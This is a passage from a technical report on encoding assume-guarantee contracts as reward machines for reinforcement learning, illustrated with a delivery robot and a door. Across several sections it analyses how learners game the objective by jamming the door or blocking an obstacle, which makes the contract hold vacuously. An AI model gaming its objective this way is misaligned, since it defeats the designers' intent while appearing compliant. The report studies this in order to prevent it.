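| G satisfied | 0.75 | 1 |

They intend the numbers only as an order of preference, but a learner maximises an average, so the sizes matter too. Another of their rankings, for systems that should tolerate errors, gives 2 whenever G is satisfied, 1 if the assumption and G are both violated, and 0 if only G is violated. This is reasonable as a ranking because satisfying G is always best, but using it as a reward has the same effect as setting r_E = 0.5. A robot that can deliver in only 40% of runs would earn 0.8 on average by trying to deliver, but 1 by jamming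 the door.

### Large penalties and discarded runs

A designer who wants to prevent both hits and door failures might set the reward to −1 for each and 0 for a run that times out. Suppose that early in training the robot delivers in 40% of runs, hits the door in 35%, sees the door fail in 15% and runs out of time in 10%. Its average reward is 0.40 − 0.35 − 0.15 = −0.10, so it would do better by standing still, which earns 0. The same is true whenever breaks of A and G together outnumber deliveries. They usually do at the start of training, so the robot may learn to stand still before it learns to deliver.

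However, a robot that stands still violates its contract if the assumption holds, because no parcel arrives. If the designer also sets the reward for a timeout to −1, the expected reward becomes 2p_d − 1, which ranks policies in the same order as setting r_E = 0.

Another option is to discard every run in which A failed, since the contract requires nothing in those runs, and score the robot on the rest. This rewards the robot for breaking A in runs where it might not deliver. The robot that jams the door when its battery is low breaks A in half its runs and delivers in all the others. It therefore scores 100% but delivers only 50 parcels in 100 runs, while the policy that never jams the door scores 90% and delivers 90.

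Discarding runs amounts to a generous choice of r_E. Suppose the robot gets a fresh run whenever A breaks, and let V be its expected reward. Then V = p_d + p_b · V, so

V = p_d / (1 − p_b)

This is the success rate among the runs that remain. A broken assumption is therefore worth V, the same as a new attempt. As the robot gets better at delivering, it gains more by abandoning a difficult run.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the learning algorithm. Policy-gradient methods change each action's probability according to the rewards of the runs in which it occurred. If the program drops the broken runs and uses the raw rewards of the rest, the average update points in the same direction as with r_E = 0. Programs often subtract the average reward first to reduce noise. If they subtract the average reward of the remaining runs, the update instead increases the success rate among those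 runs, so selection is rewarded again.

### Four objectives compared

The designer can choose between four objectives:

| Objective | What the learner maximises | What this encourages | Who gets the blame when the door fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication (r_E = 1) | p_d + p_b | delivering or breaking A, whichever is easier | nobody, even if the robot jammed the door |
| Conjunction (r_E = 0) | p_d | delivering, and avoiding unreliable doors | the robot, even if it did nothing wrong |
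| Success given A | p_d / (1 − p_b) | breaking A in runs that are going badly | nobody, because the run no longer counts |
| Worst case over environments that satisfy A | the lowest p_d with any such environment | caution, even against rare kinds of door | nobody, because these doors never fail |

As an example of the worst-case objective, suppose the contract permits two kinds of door, one that stays open after a request and one that opens for a single step. A fast policy delivers in 95% of runs with the first kind and 60% with the second. A careful policy delivers in 90% and 85%, respectively. If nine doors in ten are of the first kind, the fast policy has the better average, 91.5% against 89.5%. The worst-case objective ranks the careful policy higher because its lowest rate is 85%, compared with 60% for the fast policy.

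The robot gains nothing by jamming the door under this objective, which covers only environments where A stays true whatever the robot does. A simulator that lets the robot jam the door is not one of these environments, so training in it optimises a different objective. Learning against the worst case also needs special algorithms, which the report covers later when it discusses learners that depend on one another.

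Aminof and colleagues compare the implication with the requirement that the agent reach its goal against every environment strategy that guarantees A. A strategy that always satisfies the implication also meets this requirement, but the converse is false. In their example, the environment first sets y and the agent then sets x. The assumption is "if y, then x" and the goal is "if y, then not x". To guarantee the assumption, the environment has to make y false, because otherwise the agent could make x false. The goal then always holds, so every agent strategy meets the requirement. But an agent that always makes x true violates the implication if the environment makes y true.

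They also prove that if A is an assumption the environment can enforce, a strategy exists for one requirement exactly when one exists for the other. A synthesis tool can therefore solve the implication and still get a strategy that works in every such environment. This result doesn't transfer to a learner that maximises an average and can jam a door.

The conjunction seems the safest of the four for training a single robot. The earlier runs showed that it is a poor standard for judging the robot after the door has failed, but the designer can train with r_E = 0 and judge the robot by the "as long as" reading.

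### Strategies that leave the environment room

Majumdar and colleagues keep the implication and add a second condition, which they call non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the robot's strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its assumption while the robot follows the same strategy. If L is the set of infinite runs the strategy allows, L_A is the set of runs that satisfy the assumption and pfx gives the finite prefixes of a set of runs, the condition is

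pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ L_A)

A robot that parks in the lower left cell violates this condition, because the obstacle can then never return to that cell.

The standard algorithm blocked the obstacle in all five sizes of maze tested. When it ranks states, it does not distinguish states where the robot can reach its goal from states where the robot can keep the obstacle from reaching the obstacle's goal. A learner with r_E = 1 has the same problem, because a guaranteed delivery and a guaranteed break of the assumption both have the value 1.

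The new algorithm finds non-conflicting strategies, but they are larger and take longer to compute. For a maze with three columns and 20 rows, it took 201 seconds to produce a strategy with 5,799 states, while the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to produce a blocking strategy with 64. Much of the difference in size arises because blocking is so simple. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard strategy grew to 3,926 states and the new one had 6,000. The worst-case running time of both algorithms grows at the same rate with the number of states.

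No reward machine can express non-conflictingness, because it is not a property of individual runs. The trace {req}, ∅ can come from a robot that stood back while the door failed, or from one that leaned on the door. Both robots get the same reward because their labels are the same. They differ in which other runs were possible, so the designer has to examine the policy itself.

### Checking a learned policy

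Majumdar and colleagues point out that on a finite graph the condition becomes a reachability question. If the assumption is that some event keeps recurring, a state with that event must be reachable from every state the strategy can reach. The door's assumption is a safety property and the runs are finite, so the condition needs a small adaptation. From every reachable state in which A still holds, it must be possible to finish the run without breaking A.

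For a policy that chooses one action in each state, a designer can check this as follows:

1. Build a finite model of the robot and the door, and combine it with the reward machine. Include the time remaining.
2. In each state, keep only the action that the policy chooses, with one edge for each possible response of the environment.
3. Find all states that are reachable from the start.
4. Mark every state in which a run ends with A intact. Then work backwards, marking each state that has an edge to a marked state.
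5. Report a conflict if any reachable state is unmarked, apart from those in which A is already broken.

If the robot makes a request and leans on the door, the only edge from the next state leads to b, so the check leaves that state unmarked and reports a conflict. The designer can then forbid leaning on the door while a request is pending and train again. The check takes time proportional to the number of states and edges, so the hard part is building a good model.

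The check can give a wrong answer if the model allows too many door responses or too few. If the model includes an edge on which the door opens against the parked robot, the check misses the jamming. If the model leaves out responses that the real door can make, the check may never examine some of the states the robot can reach.

The check also doesn't account for probabilities, so the robot that makes 300 requests passes because the door could open every time. To detect this behavior, the designer can compare how often A breaks under the learned policy with how often it breaks under a simple reference policy that makes one request per delivery.

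Majumdar and colleagues also caution that their condition requires only that the environment has some way to satisfy its assumption, and the real environment may be unable to use it. If the obstacle has to recharge in the lower left cell before it can go to the upper right, a strategy that leaves only the direct route open still blocks it. A door whose motor starts only after a few seconds with nobody nearby would cause the same problem.

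### What the robot should do after a break

The door machine ends the episode in b, so the robot never practises what to do after the door has failed. Bloem and colleagues call the resulting behaviour lazy. Their example is a flight controller that must work only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When one plane too many arrives, a controller built from the implication may stop serving planes altogether, although it could have handled most of them or responded slightly later.

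Some of the synthesis methods they review address this by tolerating a limited number of violations. For example, a k-resilient system must keep its guarantees through up to k violations of its safety assumptions, provided that it then has long enough periods without violations to recover. The door's automaton cannot represent recovery because it never leaves a× after the first failure.

A simpler change is to let the episode continue after a break, with r_E = 0 at the break and a reward of c for a delivery afterwards. If c = 1, the assumption no longer affects the reward, and only the break signal records whether it held. If c = 0.75, as in the cooperative ranking above, the robot has an incentive to deliver after a break but gets more reward for delivering without one.

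In *Reward Interfaces with Best-Effort Implementations*, Dewes and Dimitrova develop this idea of graded duties into a theory of components. A component may make assumptions about the inputs it receives from other components, but it must accept external inputs in every state. A reward function assigns a value to each trace. An implementation is "good enough" if, for every sequence of inputs, it achieves the highest value that any behaviour could achieve with those inputs.

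In one example, a system relays two kinds of message. It earns 1 if only one kind arrives and the system relays it. If both kinds arrive, it earns ½ for relaying them in the right order and ¼ for the wrong order. If no message arrives, it earns 0 but is still good enough, because nothing better was possible.

Suppose the warehouse has a side hatch, and the designer treats the door's position as an external input. A delivery through the door could earn a reward of 1, and a delivery through the hatch ½. If the door stays shut, the robot still has to deliver through the hatch, whereas the original contract would no longer require anything of it.

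The designer has to state in the reward function that the robot can use the door only when it is open. The best possible value depends only on that function, so without this condition a delivery through a closed door would count as possible. Some specifications also have no good-enough implementation. If the robot must commit to the door or the hatch before it knows whether the door will open, either choice will be wrong for some sequence of inputs. Deciding whether a good-enough implementation exists takes exponential time, but checking a given one takes polynomial time.

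The theory does not prevent jamming, because it compares a robot only with others that receive the same inputs. By that standard, a robot that jams the door and then uses the hatch has done as well as possible with a door that stays shut. This case does not arise in Dewes and Dimitrova's model, where a component cannot block an external input. A real robot might jam the door if the designer rewards hatch deliveries only after the door has failed. If every hatch delivery earns a reward of ½, whether or not the door has failed, a robot in difficulty can go straight to the hatch and gains nothing by jamming the door first.

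## What maximising the reward proves about the contract

Suppose a designer builds the door machine with r_E = 0 and trains the robot until its average reward stops rising. It is tempting to conclude that the robot now meets its contract, but this conclusion combines four different claims:

- **Encoding:** the machine gives the right verdict on every run.
- **Optimality:** a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the probability of success.
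- **Convergence:** the learning algorithm approaches such a policy.
- **Certification:** the policy the robot has now succeeds with at least a stated probability, such as 0.95.

The induction proof for the door machine showed that the machine encodes its contract, provided the labels are correct. Optimality depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the length of the runs, and convergence depends on the algorithm.

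Certification concerns one policy in one environment. It does not follow from the other claims, because even the best policy may be poor. If the door fails in 40% of runs whatever the robot does, and the only route to the customer is through that door, no policy can deliver in more than 60% of runs. Certification also doesn't require optimality or convergence, since a handwritten policy can pass the same test.

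### Optimality for runs that end

Let "success" mean that a run ends in state d, where the robot has delivered with no earlier hit and the assumption intact. With r_E = 0, the machine pays 1 on entering d and 0 on every other step. Let R be the total reward of a run, without discounting. Because d is terminal, the machine pays at most once, so R is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it does not. For every policy π,

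E_π[R] = 1 · P_π(success) + 0 · P_π(failure) = P_π(success)

Every policy's expected reward equals its probability of success, so the same policies maximise both. A policy whose expected reward is within, say, 0.01 of the maximum therefore has a success probability within 0.01 of the maximum.

The proof holds for any event that gives a reward of 1, so if r_E = 1, the learner instead maximises the probability of satisfying the "as long as" reading.

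Jothimurugan and colleagues prove a similar result for any specification that the first H steps of a run decide. Their reward function gives a reward of 1 after H steps if the run satisfies the specification. Discounting doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it shrinks the reward of every successful run by the same factor. However, the learner gets no feedback before step H.

Rewards this rare make learning slow, so designers often add intermediate rewards for progress. The proof then applies only if the additions leave the optimal policies unchanged. In a nine-room example from Bansal's (2022) overview, also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, an agent must reach either of two rooms and then a third. Methods that translated the specification into rewards taught the agent to enter whichever of the two rooms was easier to reach, although that room had no direct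 path to the third.

### How discounting changes the best policy

Many algorithms need a discount factor γ below 1, and the machine normally pays at the moment of delivery. Early success is then worth more than late success. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.8, always at step 2, and another succeeds with probability 0.9, always at step 20. If the first step counts as step 0, a reward at step k contributes γᵏ to the return, so the expected returns are 0.8γ² and 0.9γ²⁰:

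| γ | Quick policy | Slow policy | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.32 | quick |
| 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.74 | quick |
| 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.88 | slow |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | slow |

The slow policy has the higher expected return when γ¹⁸ > 0.8/0.9, or γ above about 0.9935. At the common setting of 0.99, a perfect learner would choose the fast policy, which fails twice as often. A designer who wants fast deliveries may be happy with that, but the contract doesn't require speed. A deadline in the guarantee would make it a requirement.

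If every run ends by step H, a policy with success probability p has a discounted return between γᴴp and p. The policy with the highest discounted return therefore succeeds with at least γᴴ times the best possible probability. For H = 20, this factor is only 0.36 at γ = 0.95, but 0.98 at γ = 0.999.

Without a time limit, no discount factor is safe in every environment. In an example adapted from Jothimurugan and colleagues, the robot has two options. It can take a shortcut that delivers immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise never, or it can spend one step walking to a lift, which then arrives with probability ε at each later step and completes the delivery. The lift is certain to arrive eventually, but taking it earns the higher return only if γ > 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, waiting for the lift is worth about 0.09, while the shortcut is worth 0.5. The designer would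 have to know ε to choose γ, but in reinforcement learning such probabilities are not given in advance.

More elaborate rewards don't help. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no reward machine with discounted rewards works for the task "eventually reach the goal" in every environment. Their proof compares a direct action with a waiting action:

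1. Suppose the direct action always reaches the goal and waiting never does. The machine must then give the direct action a higher return, by some margin.
2. Change the probabilities slightly, so that the direct action occasionally fails and waiting reaches the goal with certainty, but usually after a very long time.
3. Waiting is now the better choice. But if the change is small enough, the discounted returns hardly move, and the direct action still has the higher return.

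The argument covers any reward that depends on the history, even one that needs unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues note that it also extends to safety requirements such as "never hit the door".

### Contracts over unending runs

A warehouse robot may work for months without a natural end to its run. Its contract might assume that the door keeps opening and guarantee that the robot keeps delivering:

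A = □◇open

G = □◇del

No prefix of a run determines whether either formula holds, and an unending run has no last label after which a DFA could accept or reject it. DFAs can still handle unending runs when a prefix is enough to determine the result, as when a hit violates "never hit the door". But they cannot express that an event keeps recurring, so a machine built from DFAs for this contract would never enter b, f or d.

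Automata for infinite traces accept a run based on which states it visits infinitely often. A deterministic Rabin automaton, for instance, has a list of pairs of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in the first set infinitely often and every state in the second set only finitely often. These automata can express exactly the ω-regular properties, which include everything that LTL can express.

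Two pairs are enough for the implication A → G. The first requires infinitely many deliveries, and the second requires that the door open only finitely often. A robot can satisfy the second pair by jamming the door, so it can again satisfy the implication vacuously. Since no single step breaks A, there is also no transition on which to give r_E or send the break signal.

Hahn and colleagues (2019) showed how to learn such properties through a reachability task. As Alur and colleagues describe it, the method uses an automaton in which a successful run must keep visiting accepting states. After each visit, the simulator moves the run to an extra sink state with a small probability 1 − λ, and the learner maximises the probability of reaching the sink. A run that visits accepting states forever reaches the sink with probability 1. A run that eventually stops visiting them violates the formula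 but can still reach the sink. With λ = 0.99, a run that makes five visits reaches it with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, and a run that makes 100 visits reaches it with probability 63%.

If λ is close enough to 1, an optimal policy for reaching the sink is also optimal for the original formula. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so users pick a value near 1 and hope it is close enough. A later method with two discount factors has the same drawback.

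Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, which does not favour early rewards. For "eventually reach the goal", the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the robot reaches the goal. This average is 1 if the robot ever gets there and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of success. Alur and colleagues use this to translate reachability and safety, but they prove that no reward machine that reads only labels can do the same for "b keeps recurring".

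A robot that must keep returning to its charger shows why. Charging once every million steps satisfies the requirement as fully as charging constantly. But a finite reward machine must give constant charging a higher average reward than never charging, and a robot that charges rarely enough gets almost the same average reward as one that never charges. The learner will then prefer a policy that leads to constant charging with probability 0.99, and to no charging otherwise, over one that is certain to keep charging but does so rarely.

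Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that a reward machine that also reads the environment's states and actions can do better for every ω-regular property, which was still an open question in 2021. Their machine records which transitions the robot has experienced. From these it computes loops that would satisfy the formula if the robot stayed in them forever, and it selects one for each state that lies on such a loop. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows the selected loop. If the robot leaves the loop, the rewards stop and can resume only after it discovers a new transition. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability of satisfying the formula.

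The memory can be very large. With three cells, two actions and two automaton states, there are up to 36 different transitions and so up to 2³⁶ (almost 69 billion) sets of experienced transitions. The result also assumes that the environment is finite and that the robot observes its full state.

Le and colleagues then show how to learn an optimal policy in the limit. In round k, their program runs a standard algorithm for discounted rewards with γ = 1 − 1/k, an accuracy of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the program returns is optimal, but the program can't detect when it has reached that round.

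*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler method by restricting both the formulas and the environments. The formulas must be "absolute liveness" properties, for which "φ" and "eventually φ" mean the same, so no finite prefix affects the result. In the basic version, the environment must be "communicating", meaning the robot can get from any state to any other. The robot then learns in a single run, without resets.

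The guarantee □◇del is an absolute liveness property, but "never hit the door" is not, because a single hit violates it permanently. Permanent verdicts are also a problem because, as Kazemi and colleagues point out, the product of a communicating environment and an automaton may no longer be communicating. They construct special reward machines to avoid this, and those machines have to avoid states like the door's broken state a×, which the automaton never leaves. The method therefore suits a contract about recurring events, but not one that must record a broken assumption permanently.

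### How many samples are enough

Learning in the limit gives no guarantee at any particular time. The usual stronger standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, a PAC algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the designer does not know them.

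Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. Even "eventually deliver" is not finitary.

Their counterexample amounts to a robot facing two unmarked buttons. Each press of the good button opens the way with probability p, and each press of the bad one locks it forever with probability p. Otherwise, nothing happens. Always pressing the good button succeeds with certainty in the end, and always pressing the bad one never succeeds. Until a press has some effect, the robot cannot tell them apart. After N presses there is still a chance of at least (1 − p)ᴺ that nothing has happened, which leads to the lower bound

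N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the robot needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms in this environment with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The chance of learning a near-optimal policy reached 1 with enough samples, but the number needed rose steeply as p fell.

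A time limit solves the problem because very rare events then hardly matter. If p is one in a million and the robot has 100 presses, even the good button works in only about 0.01% of runs, so choosing the bad one barely lowers the chance of success. With a time limit, the door contract is finitary, and PAC algorithms exist for it. The deadline, which was added earlier to make a broken assumption detectable, therefore also makes the task learnable from finitely many samples.

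If a time limit is unacceptable, the designer can supply knowledge about the environment instead. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several kinds of knowledge that restore PAC guarantees, including a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities and a list of which transitions are possible. In the button example, a designer who knows that p is at least 0.001 can work out how long to keep pressing. Yang and colleagues also mention algorithms that output the best ε they can achieve in a given time, although this may be ε = 1, which guarantees nothing.

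### Convergence with a table and with a neural network

The classic convergence theorem for Q-learning, by Watkins and Dayan (1992), covers tables with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1. The entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 if

- the learner keeps updating every entry, without end;
- the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.

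A learning rate of 1/n for an entry's nth update meets the second condition, but a constant rate such as 0.5 does not, and the entries will keep fluctuating if outcomes are random. Alur and colleagues add that convergence in the limit can be arbitrarily slow, and that its speed depends on the unknown probabilities.

The optimality proof used γ = 1, which the theorem excludes, but the values still converge if runs have a time limit and the state includes the time remaining. The values for the last step depend only on immediate rewards, so they converge first. The values for each earlier step then converge in turn, because they depend on those for the step after it.

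Without a time limit, using γ = 1 can fail badly. Suppose the robot can either wait in the hall or go to the door, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends the run. The correct value of both actions is 0.9, since the robot can still go after waiting. A robot that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never delivers, even though its table is correct. The table may also be wrong. If a streak of successes raises the entry for going to 0.95, the entry for waiting rises too, and no later update lowers the waiting entry, because each update moves it towards the largest entry in the same state.

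An end component is a set of states in which the agent can choose to remain forever. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) presents Quasar, an algorithm for environments that have no end components. There, Quasar learns reachability in the limit without a parameter such as λ that depends on the environment. The paper names only two earlier algorithms with guarantees in the limit, one for reachability and one by Le and colleagues for full LTL. Both estimate a model of the environment. For 1,000 states and four actions, such a model can need four million entries, while Quasar's table has 4,000. A time limit rules out end components during a run, because the time remaining decreases at every step.

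If the robot sees camera images, no table is large enough, so a neural network estimates the values instead. Each update changes the network's estimates for many states at once, so the proof for tables no longer applies. Training may settle on a poor policy or not settle at all. Finite-sample bounds exist for some settings without tables, but they require special structure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a bound that grows as d³H⁴/ε² for environments in which d features describe the transitions linearly. Doubling the run length H multiplies this bound by 16, and a designer can rarely show that camera images have such a structure.

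Networks also make it harder to fix discounting by moving γ closer to 1. According to Kazemi and colleagues, most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, and a network may be too imprecise to separate the best action from the next best. In the example with the quick and slow policies, γ = 0.994 is just high enough to favour the slow policy, which has a return of 0.798 compared with 0.790 for the quick one. An error of 0.01 in the network's estimates could reverse the choice and lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

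The network changes neither the machine nor its rewards, so the encoding and optimality results still hold. But training is no longer guaranteed to find the policy they describe, so the designer has to test the policy it produces.

### Certifying the policy in hand

To test a policy, the designer stops all learning, runs the policy n times and counts the successes. Let p be the true probability of success and p̂ the observed share. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share is too optimistic by t or more:

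P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)). For n = 1,000, t is about 0.039. If all 1,000 runs succeed, the designer can state with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.96.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when no run fails. A policy with success probability p completes n runs without a failure with probability pⁿ, and p¹⁰⁰⁰ is below 0.05 when p is under about 0.997. The same data therefore support an exact lower bound of about 0.997. Certifying 0.99 with this calculation takes 299 runs without a failure, while Hoeffding's inequality requires almost 15,000.

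No number of successful runs can certify a success probability of exactly 1. A fault that occurs once in a million steps will probably not appear in 1,000 runs of 20 steps. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) treats certification as a separate learning problem, in which the algorithm is given a policy and must produce evidence that the policy meets its specification.

For a contract, the designer must also define success. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs end in a delivery, 80 end with a broken assumption, and 20 end with a hit or run out of time. Taken separately, the lower bounds are about 0.86 for delivery and 0.94 for satisfying the contract under the "as long as" reading. If the robot jammed the door in all 1,000 runs, the bound for the contract would be 0.96 with no deliveries. A useful certificate therefore reports deliveries, broken assumptions, and failures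 separately.

The inequality assumes that the runs are independent and that the designer chose the policy before seeing them. Testing 20 saved versions of a policy and reporting the best one breaks the second condition, because the best score may be partly due to luck. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 versions corrects for this and lowers the bound for 1,000 perfect runs from 0.96 to about 0.945. Alternatively, the designer can choose a version and then test it on new runs.

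Automated searches need the same care. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) introduces AutoSpec, which looks for parts of a specification that a learner fails to satisfy and tries up to four kinds of refinement on each. It keeps the first one whose estimated success probability exceeds a threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. Like encoding, this is a claim about single runs. The success probability is only an estimate, and a designer would need new runs to certify it.

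Stopping the test as soon as the result looks good also favours lucky results. Confidence sequences avoid this with bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to the kind of environment used here.

These bounds hold only for the environment that produced the runs. Suppose the designer tested in a simulator, and in any situation the real door and robot respond differently from the simulated ones with probability at most η at each step. Over a run of H steps, the chance of at least one different response is at most Hη, so the success probability can fall by at most that amount. With H = 20 and η = 0.01, the certified success probability falls from 0.96 in the simulator to 0.76 in the real warehouse. With H = 100 and the same η, the possible drop is 1, so no guarantee remains.

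## Learners whose contracts depend on one another

When several robots train in the same building, each robot's environment includes other learners, unlike the door in the earlier examples, which did not learn. One robot's guarantee becomes another robot's assumption, so the contracts can depend on one another in a circle.

The problem can arise in a ring of sixteen heated rooms, a test case in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, which Kazemi, Perez and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2024. Each room has its own heater and exchanges heat with its two neighbours. Suppose each room's contract is to stay between 17 and 23 degrees as long as both neighbours do. If every room is at 17 degrees and every heater is off, all sixteen rooms fall to about 16.2 degrees at the next step. Every guarantee fails, but so does every assumption, so no room has broken its contract under the "as long as"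 reading.

### Breaking the circle one step at a time

The strict form of the contract prevents this, because each room must then stay in range one step longer than its neighbours have. Whether a controller can do that depends on the physics. In the model that Kazemi and colleagues use, a room at temperature T moves to

T′ = T + 0.45(T_left + T_right − 2T) + 0.045(−1 − T) + 0.09(50 − T)u

where −1 is the temperature outside, 50 is the temperature of the heater and u, between 0 and 1, is the heater setting. With the heater fixed at u = 0.4, this simplifies to

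T′ = 0.019T + 0.45(T_left + T_right) + 1.755

If all three temperatures are between 17 and 23, the next one is between 17.4 and 22.9. Each room therefore meets the strict form, and by the earlier induction over steps, all the rooms stay in range if they start there. (The calculation is ours. Kazemi and colleagues make the general argument with traffic lights and credit it to McMillan.)

A learned controller usually keeps its guarantee only with some probability. Suppose that whenever all N components have kept their guarantees so far, each keeps its own at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. This condition holds until the first failure, so the chance that the first failure happens at any given step is at most Nε, and the chance of any failure over H steps is at most NHε. For nine traffic lights, 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 9%.

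The contract machines need the strict form for the same reason. If two robots that promised each other to stay out of a narrow passage enter it at the same step, the "as long as" form sends both machines to b. Each robot then gets r_E, and its machine records only the other robot's failure. The strict form sends both machines to f. The "as long as" form was fairer to a robot facing a door, because the door could turn a forward movement into a hit. Here the strict form is fair too, because each robot decides whether to enter.

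For safety formulas, a designer can also avoid this problem by certifying all the agents' obligations together, as *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does for its shields.

None of this helps much early in training, when the learners often break their guarantees. If a traffic light has four neighbours and each keeps its guarantee in half of its early episodes, independently of the others, the light's assumption holds in only one episode in 16. The neighbours' policies also keep changing, so the light's environment has no fixed transition probabilities and the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply. The methods below avoid both problems by training each learner against a stand-in for the others.

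### A game against the neighbours

Kazemi and colleagues use an opponent as the stand-in. Each component has a DFA that reads the labels of its own states, and the team succeeds if every DFA accepts. The components affect one another physically, so the next state of component 1 depends on its own state s₁, its action a and its neighbour's state s₂. Its controller does not observe s₂, only the neighbour's label, which is enough to follow the neighbour's DFA. In the traffic study, for example, each label gives the number of cars waiting at a neighbouring junction as fewer than 10, between 10 and 20, or more than 20.

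Finding the best joint policy with such limited information is NP-hard for runs of fixed length and undecidable for unending ones. Kazemi and colleagues therefore look for a policy with a guaranteed minimum. Component 1 plays the following game at each step:

1. The opponent picks a label for the neighbour, from those that the neighbour's DFA allows in its current state.
2. The controller sees the label and chooses an action.
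3. The opponent picks the neighbour's exact state, which must have that label.

If the label is "between 10 and 20 cars", the light has to choose its colour before the opponent picks the exact number.

Let V₁(n; s₁, q₁, q₂) be the probability of success that the controller can ensure with n steps left, where q₁ and q₂ are the states of the two DFAs. It is 1 once both DFAs have accepted, and 0 if the steps run out first. Otherwise

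V₁(n + 1; s₁, q₁, q₂) = min_ℓ max_a min_s₂ Σ P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a, s₂) V₁(n; s₁′, q₁′, q₂′)

where ℓ ranges over the allowed labels, s₂ over the states with label ℓ, and the sum over the next states s₁′. The value V₂ for the other component has the same form.

The learner finds these values with minimax-Q learning, a version of Q-learning that takes the minimum where the opponent moves and the maximum where the controller moves. The tabular version converges under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. The discount factor is below 1, which can only lower the values, so they are still a guaranteed minimum once the table has converged.

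### Why the local values multiply

The main theorem is that the two learned policies together succeed with probability at least V₁ × V₂. Its proof is an induction on the number of steps left:

1. With no steps left, the joint success probability and both local values are 1 if both DFAs have accepted, and 0 otherwise.
2. Suppose the claim holds for n steps. Once the current states and actions are fixed, the two components draw their next states independently. The expected value of the product V₁V₂ after the step is therefore the product of the two expected values.
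3. Each of these is at least the local value for n + 1 steps, because the real neighbour's label and state were among the opponent's options, and the opponent picks the worst.

Kazemi and colleagues write out this bound for two components and say that it extends to larger networks. The bound gets weaker with every added component. If each component has a local value of 0.99, the bound is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, for nine components, 0.85 for sixteen, and 0.37 for a hundred. For a team of nine to be guaranteed 0.99, each component needs a local value of about 0.9989.

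### Does the bound assume that neighbours keep their contracts?

Kazemi and colleagues also state the bound in contract terms. They take component 1's lowest probability of success over all runs of its neighbour that satisfy the neighbour's specification, do the same for component 2, and multiply the two probabilities. They claim in their proof that the recursion above computes exactly these lowest values, but we checked and found that it does not.

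In the recursion, the opponent reacts to what happens to component 1. A run fixed in advance cannot. Suppose each component tosses a coin at step 1 and sees at step 2 whether it has succeeded, which depends on both coins. There are two ways to read "the probability of success given the neighbour's run". The run can be a fixed input to component 1, or it can be something we learn about a run of the whole team. Each reading fails in one of these cases:

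| Rule for success | Product, run as fixed input | Product, run as information | True joint probability | Product from the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 needs equal coins, component 2 needs different coins | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both need equal coins | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the first row, with a fixed coin for the neighbour, each component has an even chance of success, although both can never succeed together. In the second row, if we learn that the neighbour got heads and succeeded, we know that component 1 got heads too, so its success is certain. As in the original circle, each component succeeds whenever the other does, but half the time neither does. The recursion gives 0 in both rows because its opponent sees the first coin before choosing the second. This is pessimistic but never wrong, so the main theorem, which uses the recursion, still holds. A designer should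 multiply values learned in the game rather than success rates measured with well-behaved neighbours.

A second difference is that the recursion lets the opponent pick any label for which the neighbour's DFA has a transition. The DFAs earlier in this report have a transition for every label, including those that lead to a trap state. With such a DFA, the opponent can break the neighbour's specification, and V₁ is then 0 because the neighbour's DFA never accepts. The designer therefore has to remove the trap states that were necessary for monitoring, along with every transition into them. An unbounded duty such as "eventually deliver" also needs a deadline, or the opponent can postpone the delivery until the steps run out.

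The bound remains sound without the traps. If the real neighbour breaks its specification, its local value from that point is 0, so the product is also 0. As in the induction for the rooms, each violation counts against the component that committed it.

### The grid, the rooms and the traffic lights

Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on three problems, using an ordinary laptop:

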